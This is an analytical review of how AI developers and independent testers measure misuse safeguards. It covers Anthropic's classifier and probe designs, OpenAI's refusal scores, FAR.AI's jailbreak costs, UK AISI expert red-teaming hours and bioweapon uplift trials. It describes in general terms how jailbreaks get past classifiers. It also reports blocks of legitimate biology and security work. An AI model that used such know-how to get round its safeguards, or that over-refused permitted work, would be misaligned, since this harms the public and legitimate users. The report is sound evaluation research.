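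The top bounty rose from $15,000 in the first programme to $35,000 in tests of the newer system, and Anthropic has since raised it again. The increases may mean that flaws have become harder to find, or that the earlier bounties weren't attracting enough of the people able to find them.

### The 2026 version

For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first invited more attacks on the older design. In about 695,000 attempts, testers found 13 high-risk flaws, defined as those that produced passing answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions. Four worked on all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on these.

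Many of the weaknesses arose because one classifier received only the request and another received only the answer, and some answers look harmless unless they are read with the request. Two of the attacks that got round the classifiers also reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. Cunningham and colleagues were little reassured by this, because the gap between the two results suggested that attackers could find methods that reduced accuracy less.

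Their remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Testers found two high-risk flaws in 226,000 attempts, less than half the previous rate. The one attack that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours to develop. But scoring every answer with a larger classifier increased the computation needed by half.

To save computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a less demanding classifier in front of the exchange classifier. It scored all traffic and passed on about 10%. A false alarm at this first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block anybody, so the developer can set a very low threshold for flagging. With newer models and other savings, the two-stage system used less than a fifth as much computation as the exchange classifier alone.

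The final version replaces the first-stage classifier with a probe. As a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

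Training such a probe raises a problem. Two answers may open with the same harmless sentences and then diverge, one into dangerous instructions and the other into a safety lecture. Each example has a single label for the whole exchange, so ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a block. They then weight the training error at each token *t* by

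*exp(average score at t ÷ τ)*, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens,

where *τ* sets how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can treat the harmless opening as harmless without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a heavy weight, and training pushes it down.

When the probe sends an exchange on to the full classifier, the system combines their scores:

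*final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score*

Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on recorded jailbreak attempts to check how much the probe's failures overlap with the classifier's. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone.

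Anthropic tested the finished system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all queries for refusal. Red-teamers attacked the system an estimated 198,000 times over 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that produced passing answers to all eight questions.

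| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk flaws per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two separate classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then costly one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in computation. Assuming the older design added about a quarter to the computation needed to run the model, as in the 2025 study, the new one adds about 1%. Cunningham and colleagues' final system has a refusal rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for their own version of the older design. They compare it with the 0.38% in the 2025 study, which makes the fall look larger. The final system also refuses more than the two intermediate ones.

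The new system is probably more robust than the older design, but the evidence is a single high-risk flaw found in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 such flaws on average. If flaws turn up independently, there is about a 12% chance of finding one or none even when the new system is no harder to break. Even if flaws are now rarer, a skilled person who finds one may still do so quickly, since the tester who found this one needed only 30 hours.

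### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI also screens conversations in two stages. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model trained to reason about OpenAI's rules decides whether to block the response. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a second check runs.

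In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported what it called an early result: its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers wrote while attempting six tasks related to new biological threats. The two cards give a longer series of scores for refusal training in biology, which OpenAI measures with the classifiers off. A perfect score is 1 in every column.

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Harmless requests not refused |
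|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.848 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.696 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.943 | 0.911 | 0.989 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.978 |

"Dual-use" requests could serve either research or a weapon. GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 on both kinds of risky request, but it refused about three in ten harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only about one in a hundred harmless requests, but its safety scores fell. Astra handled risky requests best of all but refused about twice as many harmless ones as Sol. The trade-off between safety and refusing harmless requests recurs from model to model, but better training has reduced it, since Astra beats GPT-5.4 on every measure.

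Safeguards can hinder security professionals much more. OpenAI tested Astra on work that defenders do, including writing a small exploit to prove that a software flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these exploit tasks under the standard safeguards, compared with 92% under the settings for approved defenders. OpenAI concedes that restricting whole accounts is imprecise and that its automated systems may flag some valuable defensive work.

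### Why most blocked requests are legitimate

A red team consists almost entirely of people making harmful requests. In ordinary traffic such requests are rare, and this changes what a block means. If *p* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the false-positive rate, then

*share of blocks that are correct = (c × p) ÷ (c × p + f × (1 − p))*

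Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and users seek help with a weapon in 100 of them, or one in 100,000. These numbers are invented. The developer can set the classifier's threshold at one of three levels.

| Invented setting | Harmful conversations caught | Legitimate conversations blocked | Legitimate share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (*f* = 0.005%) | 80 of 100 | 500 | 86% |
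| Middle (*f* = 0.05%) | 95 of 100 | 5,000 | 98% |
| Strict (*f* = 0.5%) | 99 of 100 | 50,000 | 99.8% |

Even the lenient setting blocks six legitimate conversations for every harmful one. At the middle setting's catch rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half the blocks to be correct. A high proportion of mistaken blocks is therefore normal when a classifier screens for something very rare.

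Moving from the middle setting to the strict one catches four more harmful conversations and blocks 45,000 more legitimate ones, or about 11,000 for each extra catch. A developer could defend this if one of the four might lead to an epidemic, but it would be absurd if they were about phishing emails. Developers often set a limit on false positives first, then catch as much as they can within it. Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds this way, allowing, for example, refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point on one collection of real multi-turn conversations.

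An average refusal rate also doesn't show who gets blocked. A biology classifier mostly blocks people who ask about biology. If all 5,000 mistaken blocks a day at the middle setting fall within 50,000 conversations about biological research, those researchers are blocked in one conversation in ten. The service can still report a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one conversation in 2,000, which users would barely notice if the blocks were spread evenly.

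Developers can improve these odds by using information about the user. Suppose one in 100 conversations from accounts that have already raised suspicion is harmful. In 10,000 such conversations, the middle setting would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and block only about five legitimate ones. OpenAI's Astra similarly refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk. Developers can also make a mistaken block less disruptive, for instance by having a weaker model answer the request.

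### Claude Fable 5's biology classifier

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Blocked requests went to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, so users still got an answer. Anthropic's assessments had found that Fable could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone develop a weapon.

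Anthropic knew that the setting would frustrate legitimate users. It accepted this because waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, including for everyone outside biology. The choice favoured the many users who never ask about biology over the few who ask about it often.

As with phishing emails, the text of a biology request may not reveal its purpose. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

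Over several weeks Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. On 7 August it reported that the update had cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Users could now ask Fable to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or teach them biology, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical work.

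If the requests that Fable now answers are harmless, as Anthropic believes, then about 85% of the biology blocks under the old setting were false positives. The base-rate calculation suggests a figure at least that high. The change also shows that the developer can remove many mistakes by writing better rules, rather than simply by accepting more risk. It is harder to tell how much extra risk Anthropic accepted. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, but "generally" is vague, and harmful content that the classifier misses could lead to deaths.

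The update did little for professional biologists. Fable continued to hand off requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company planned to vet those users so that it could serve them. The 85% figure therefore mostly reflects improvements for patients, students and clinicians.

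### What the developer decides before a test begins

The questions a developer sets for a red team can change the result. In Sharma and colleagues' 2025 exercise, 4 reports passed for the hardest of the ten questions and more than 30 for the easiest. The same classifier would have looked far stronger if all ten questions had been as hard as the hardest one. Before testing the last two systems in its 2026 comparison, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the bounties, so the fall in flaws from one system to the next partly reflects those changes.

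Grading adds further uncertainty. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mainly exploited the automated grader's scoring, so some answers that passed were probably of little use to an attacker, which would make the classifier better than its score. But the grader also had trouble telling general knowledge from information a person could act on, so it could also have missed useful answers.

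The choice of attacks affects comparisons between models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of a fixed set of attacks seeking severe biological harm, while Astra refused 98.2%. OpenAI generated the set with automated attackers instructed to beat its earlier models, so Sol's score was bound to be low and the gap overstates the progress. Half the attacks came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data, which is some evidence that Astra didn't merely memorise the set.

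Companies also decide which harms to test for. Anthropic's red-teaming results concern CBRN questions in a chat, and they are little guide to how well a classifier would stop an AI agent from breaking into a network. Even within biology, the results depend heavily on the test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its new classifiers blocked 64.6% of one public set of weapons-related questions, 72.3% of a public virology test, and 100% of the material from its own internal trial. Anthropic had not expected to block everything in the public sets, because the people who created them had left out the most dangerous questions. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the two lower figures ambiguous, and outsiders cannot examine the internal material behind the 100% figure.

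Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a full account of a safeguard's weaknesses would help attackers. Anthropic published a redacted version of its 2025 safeguards report. OpenAI's leaders approved Astra's release based on an internal report, which the public card summarizes. In both cases, the company that wants to sell the model also decides which evidence the public can read.

A test of all the safeguards together can hide the failure of one of them. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes an early variant of OpenAI's model that rarely refused one set of dangerous biology requests when its classifiers were off, although every variant with full safeguards refused them. OpenAI corrected the model after SecureBio reported the problem.

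The choice of testers can matter just as much. In the bounty programme for Anthropic's two-stage system, which preceded the probe, nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer every question in full detail. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

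## Independent tests: what it takes to defeat the safeguards of different models

Each developer designs its own tests, so we can't use the results to tell whether one company's safeguards are stronger than another's. Independent testers can attack several companies' models in the same way. They have mostly measured difficulty by the money or hours of expert work needed to defeat the safeguards.

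### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, compared flagship models from four companies in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe collecting 67 jailbreak components, largely from public sources, and writing software to combine them. They ran the same 1,500 combinations against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The software picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer picked the other 500 without tailoring them to any one model.

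The test set had 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. FAR.AI drafted many of them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. In the group's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers had defeated that model's safeguards in 98–100% of attempts. Timm and colleagues screened the combinations on small samples of requests and ran only the promising ones on the full set. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain.

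| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

About one in 16 random combinations of components was a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, and one in 56 was a universal jailbreak of Gemini. Of the combinations the expert chose, 77% worked against Grok and 46% against Gemini. The expert's experience made no difference against the other two models, at least with these components.

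The $58 is the average amount FAR.AI spent on queries for each universal jailbreak it found in its random search of Grok. An attacker needs only one, but has to test it enough to be sure it works. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker who screens combinations quickly and then confirms the best would spend $102 to $206 on Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini. These ranges leave out biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak of any of the four models. Skipping the quick screen raises the cost to between $719 and $954 for Grok, and to as much as $6,200 for Gemini. The order of the models stays the same under every method Timm and colleagues tried.

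FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result by saying that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok in every domain tested. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak universal in at least one domain, and neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The figure of over $14,000 is a lower bound that depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the safeguards. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, there is 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about three in 1,000. An attacker drawing from the same pool should therefore expect to try at least 333 combinations, and Timm and colleagues convert that number into a dollar cost. If they had tried 10,000 combinations without success, the bound would have been about ten times higher for the same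 safeguards. The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack they tested, which did not include attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Those cost more to run but can work better against the best-defended models.

#### What the grader missed

An automated grader decided which answers counted as successes. When people at FAR.AI checked 600 of its verdicts, they found that it seldom mistook a harmless answer for a harmful one but missed 24% of the real successes, and 33% in biology. A biology jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 67% if the grader missed a third of its successes, so it would not count as universal. The grader can't always miss that many, because ten combinations did qualify as universal in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.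 This matters less for Anthropic and OpenAI, because the reviewers found no missed successes in 200 answers from their earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

The safeguards behind Claude Fable 5's clean record in biology also blocked harmless questions. When FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, Anthropic was still blocking almost all biology queries to it. The leaderboard contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published in December, describes an index that avoids this problem by rewarding models both for refusing harmful requests, including under common attacks, and for answering harmless ones.

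#### Newer models

OpenAI and Google have released newer models since July. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, reports how often a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%.

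OpenAI's model is again harder to break, but only by a factor of two to four, whereas FAR.AI found a more than fiftyfold difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google may have improved its safeguards, but the two measures are too different to establish that. A single break gets one answer, while a universal jailbreak gets most of the answers in a domain. Even at a success rate of 1.4% per attempt, a person who makes 50 independent attempts has about an even chance of at least one break.

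### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, calls this a "pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. In the best-known comparison, between two models released six months apart, the team needed about 10 minutes for the first and over seven hours for the second.

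The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that both tests concerned biological misuse. The experts broke the first model with a publicly known attack but had to develop a new one for the second. The institute doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell whether the roughly fortyfold increase reflects one company's progress or a difference between companies.

Davies says the team also developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. Seven hours of work in the second test therefore probably indicates a stronger defence than seven hours would have in the first. But the UK AI Security Institute has since automated some of this work with a technique, announced in February 2026, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a team has such a tool, the time it took to find earlier jailbreaks by hand is a poor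 guide to how long the next one will take.

Safeguards that hold well in one domain may barely work in another. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get round the biology safeguards and about 10 minutes to get round those for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Even within a single domain, the institute found that a model answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

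By December 2025 the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers, which were about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Experts took ten minutes to break one model and seven hours to break another.

### Why investment predicted robustness better than capability

The institute and Gray Swan compared how well models resisted attack in a public contest with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models did slightly better, but capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The contest covered attacks on AI agents and many kinds of harmful request, so the figure may not be exactly the same for questions about weapons.

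The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on the effort a developer puts into building and testing its defences. It didn't publish figures for that investment, so this conclusion rests on individual cases. The most persuasive is the model whose safeguards took five hours to break on biology and 10 minutes on other subjects. The model was equally capable in both tests, so general capability can't explain the difference. Davies attributes the difference to companies' dedicated work on a narrow set of dangerous requests.

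FAR.AI's results fit this explanation. Timm and colleagues credit the strength of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. By contrast, SpaceXAI's newer model, Grok 4.5, improved on Grok 4.3 only in biology, where it resisted all the expert's attacks. In every other domain, it had a similar or larger number of universal jailbreaks.

Investment in safeguards works because a developer can target a particular weakness, as Anthropic did with its classifiers for weapons questions. A model doesn't gain these defences by getting better at science. The institute warns that a more capable model may even be easier to attack if its developer doesn't strengthen the defences to match.

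The same investment in safeguards may still protect some domains less than others. The institute points out that a domain with few harmless uses is easier to defend without blocking legitimate users, and cybersecurity has many harmless uses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the risky cases in a deliberately difficult biology test and 80.6% in a cybersecurity test. The two sets of cases differ, so the comparison is rough.

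### Why GPT-5.6 passed one test and failed another

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain. But OpenAI reports that the UK institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of their tests, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI's account is easier to believe because the company gains nothing by exaggerating this result.

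The two tests had very different designs.

| | FAR.AI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The week after the launch | Several rounds up to the launch |
| Attacks | A fixed set, the same for every model | New ones that experts developed for this model |
| Inside information | None | The safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier verdicts |
| Tasks | Questions in a chat | Included long tasks for an agent |

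FAR.AI's result means that an attacker is unlikely to break GPT-5.6 Sol with a random mixture of common attacks, but the institute's result shows that a skilled team with inside information can build an attack that works. FAR.AI also attacked a version with stronger safeguards, because OpenAI had worked between rounds to fix the jailbreaks that the institute had reported. The institute still expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

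Neither test covers a skilled attacker without inside information, which would describe most serious criminals. The institute's experts could see at once which parts of an attack the classifiers had caught. An attacker who couldn't see this would probably need longer, but the published results don't show how much longer.

Tests of GPT-5.5, the previous model, had produced the same pair of results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. Finding it took six hours, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June and found no universal jailbreak.

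A developer can't infer that a model is safe from the size of its automated search for jailbreaks, because a large search can miss a weakness that a person finds quickly. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on a cybersecurity benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol solves 83.6% of the benchmark's tasks without a jailbreak. With safeguards blocking harmful requests, the model solved 10% using the jailbreak, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Yet a few experts using a different approach found working jailbreaks in hours.

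With the safeguards turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the same attack, so the jailbreak had barely reduced its ability. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. They advised developers not to rely on such a loss of performance in their safety cases.

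### A proposed minimum standard

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard for safeguards. To meet it, a developer must ensure that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably produce usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues argue that the standard is modest, because the necessary defences are publicly described and several companies already use them. They recommend screening requests, answers and the model's reasoning. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard in the July results.

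Failing this standard shows that ordinary attacks work on a model and that its developer has not adopted defences its competitors already use. Passing is less informative because it shows only that the listed attacks don't work. The UK institute's results for GPT-5.6 clearly illustrate how much room that leaves for other attacks. A pass will also mean less over time if developers train their models on the published list, although FAR.AI plans to keep revising it. Since the standard sets no limit on false positives, a company could also meet it by blocking whole subjects.

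FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. It seems better suited to the second use, because the test is cheap and can quickly identify the weakest models. But it excludes the most effective attacks, so a government could not treat a pass as proof of safety.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum also wants to grade each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Like CNAS's criteria, these grades would record how easily other people can use a jailbreak once someone has found it, as well as how hard the jailbreak was to find. But *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, finds no agreed way to judge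 whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models.

### What the costs and hours mean for different attackers

The $58 price covers queries to the model for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software for combining attacks and grading the answers, so a novice can't get a jailbreak just by paying it. Timm and colleagues therefore treat their prices as a guide to relative difficulty for anyone without those tools. But jailbreaking the weaker models doesn't take much skill. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that a person could find the components of some working jailbreaks in about 15 minutes of searching. One random combination in 16 worked against Grok 4.5, so a patient beginner might succeed by trial and error.

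A novice attacking the stronger models lacks skill more than money or time. The hypothetical novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has up to $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on the project. That budget is about twice FAR.AI's lower bound for Fable and Sol, and two weeks is far longer than seven hours. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need much longer than its experts did, which is plausible but untested. There is slight evidence for this from Gray Swan's jailbreaking contest, where only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, all of whom had chosen to enter, achieved even one break. Most novices would do better to look for someone else's jailbreak or switch to a weaker model.

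A criminal group that can't jailbreak a model itself can hire an expert. At $520 an hour, the rate that a top bounty winner could have earned from Anthropic, six hours of expert work costs about $3,100. Without the institute's inside information, the work might take ten times as long and cost $31,000. A gang that extorts money from companies could recover that from a single victim and use the same jailbreak to attack the next. Cyberattacks are also the domain where the institute's experts kept finding universal jailbreaks.

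The developer can hinder such a group more by finding and fixing the jailbreak quickly. If the fix comes after a year, the group has paid $31,000 for a year's use, but if it comes after a week, the group must pay that much every week and risk OpenAI noticing the search and banning its accounts. The speed of repair and the chance of a ban may matter more to a criminal business than the hours needed for the first break, but neither FAR.AI's prices nor the institute's hours include them.

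A state has the resources to do all of this. It can employ a permanent team of experts to find a new jailbreak each time the developer blocks one. OpenAI does count mid-tier states among the attackers it wants to hinder, because it thinks they still lack the skills and staff for the most damaging cyberattacks. But the institute's results make it doubtful that the safeguards could keep a state's experts out for long. The experts would still have to send their requests through OpenAI's computers, where investigators might notice a pattern and learn what the state was trying to attack.

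## Trials with people: how much a model's help adds

A safeguard can prevent only the harm that the model's help would have added. Suppose six in 100 novices could complete a dangerous project with a search engine, and eight in 100 could do it with an unguarded model. A perfect safeguard would then prevent two of those eight successes.

To measure uplift directly, researchers randomly give some people the model and others only the internet, then compare how far each group gets. They usually turn safeguards off for these trials, so the measured uplift is the most that a safeguard on the model could prevent. Tests of the model alone can't measure uplift, because a person may misapply a correct answer or might have found it elsewhere.

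### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given goals but had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

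An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from the models cutting a novice's chances by three quarters to more than doubling them.

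The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had not expected this, and neither had the biologists and experienced forecasters who tried to predict the outcome in a companion study.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

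About 45 people would have finished if the planning assumption had held, but only nine did. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

If the internet group's 6.6% is taken as exact, the interval runs from about five fewer successes per 100 novices to almost 11 more. In the invented example of 1,000 attackers, an uplift of two percentage points from an unguarded model led to 20 extra attacks a year. To reliably detect a rise of that size, from 6.6% to 8.6%, a trial would need well over 2,000 people in each group. An uplift that would matter a great deal for a weapon can therefore easily be too small for any affordable trial to detect.

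In the secondary results, the AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but this was one comparison among many, and leaving out the people who dropped out weakens the random assignment.

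Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis devised after the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical one by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little, and a fivefold effect on a typical task looks very unlikely.

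### Why plans on paper gave a different answer

Anthropic had found a much larger effect in a trial without laboratory work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the internet group and made substantially fewer critical errors. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference, and Anthropic attributes the change to better models.

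Anthropic's result probably differs from the laboratory trial's because its participants had to produce a written plan, which a language model can write for them. Someone who copies out a good answer has done much of what the graders score. In a laboratory, the same person has to carry out the instructions by hand, and a mistake may not show for days. Better models can't explain the difference, because Hong and colleagues' volunteers could use Opus 4 too. Volunteers in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

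Novices also struggle to tell when a model is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group did, but was no more likely to request the right ones.

The two trials also covered different parts of a project. Anthropic's trial was about acquiring a weapon, while Hong and colleagues gave their volunteers a stocked laboratory, so the volunteers didn't have to obtain materials. Both results could be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises the chance of a sound plan from 25% to 50%, and that 5% of people with a sound plan succeed in the laboratory with or without AI. The overall chance of success doubles, but only from 1.25% to 2.5%. Whether that counts as large uplift depends on how many people try and how much damage a success would do.

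An earlier laboratory pilot at Anthropic in 2024 suggested that hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle than many people thought. It found no uplift, but all eight participants, including those who had only the internet, did surprisingly well at some basic procedures. Hong and colleagues' volunteers also did better than expected at growing cells, but most of them did not complete the later tasks, so how much hands-on skill matters seems to depend heavily on how complex the work is.

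### Experts and newer models

Anthropic has relied more on exercises with experts for its 2026 models, because it now also assesses whether a model could help a capable team create a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes several of these exercises. Participants generally used a version of the model with the safeguards removed. Specialists tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

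In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Only two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests the model made up for much of the missing expertise. But every team had the model, so nobody knows how the same people would have done without it.

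Anthropic tried to fill that gap by asking the participants, and seven of nine said the task would have been impossible without the model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes similar figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. These participants used the configuration with looser biology safeguards. Graders estimated that their work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

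These are guesses about something that didn't happen, and Hong and colleagues' trial gives a reason to distrust them. During the trial, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it did.

The Mythos 5.1 exercises help explain the novices' poor results. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while other users carried them forward. Some of these errors were off by a factor of ten or more. The same model could therefore help an expert considerably and a beginner very little.

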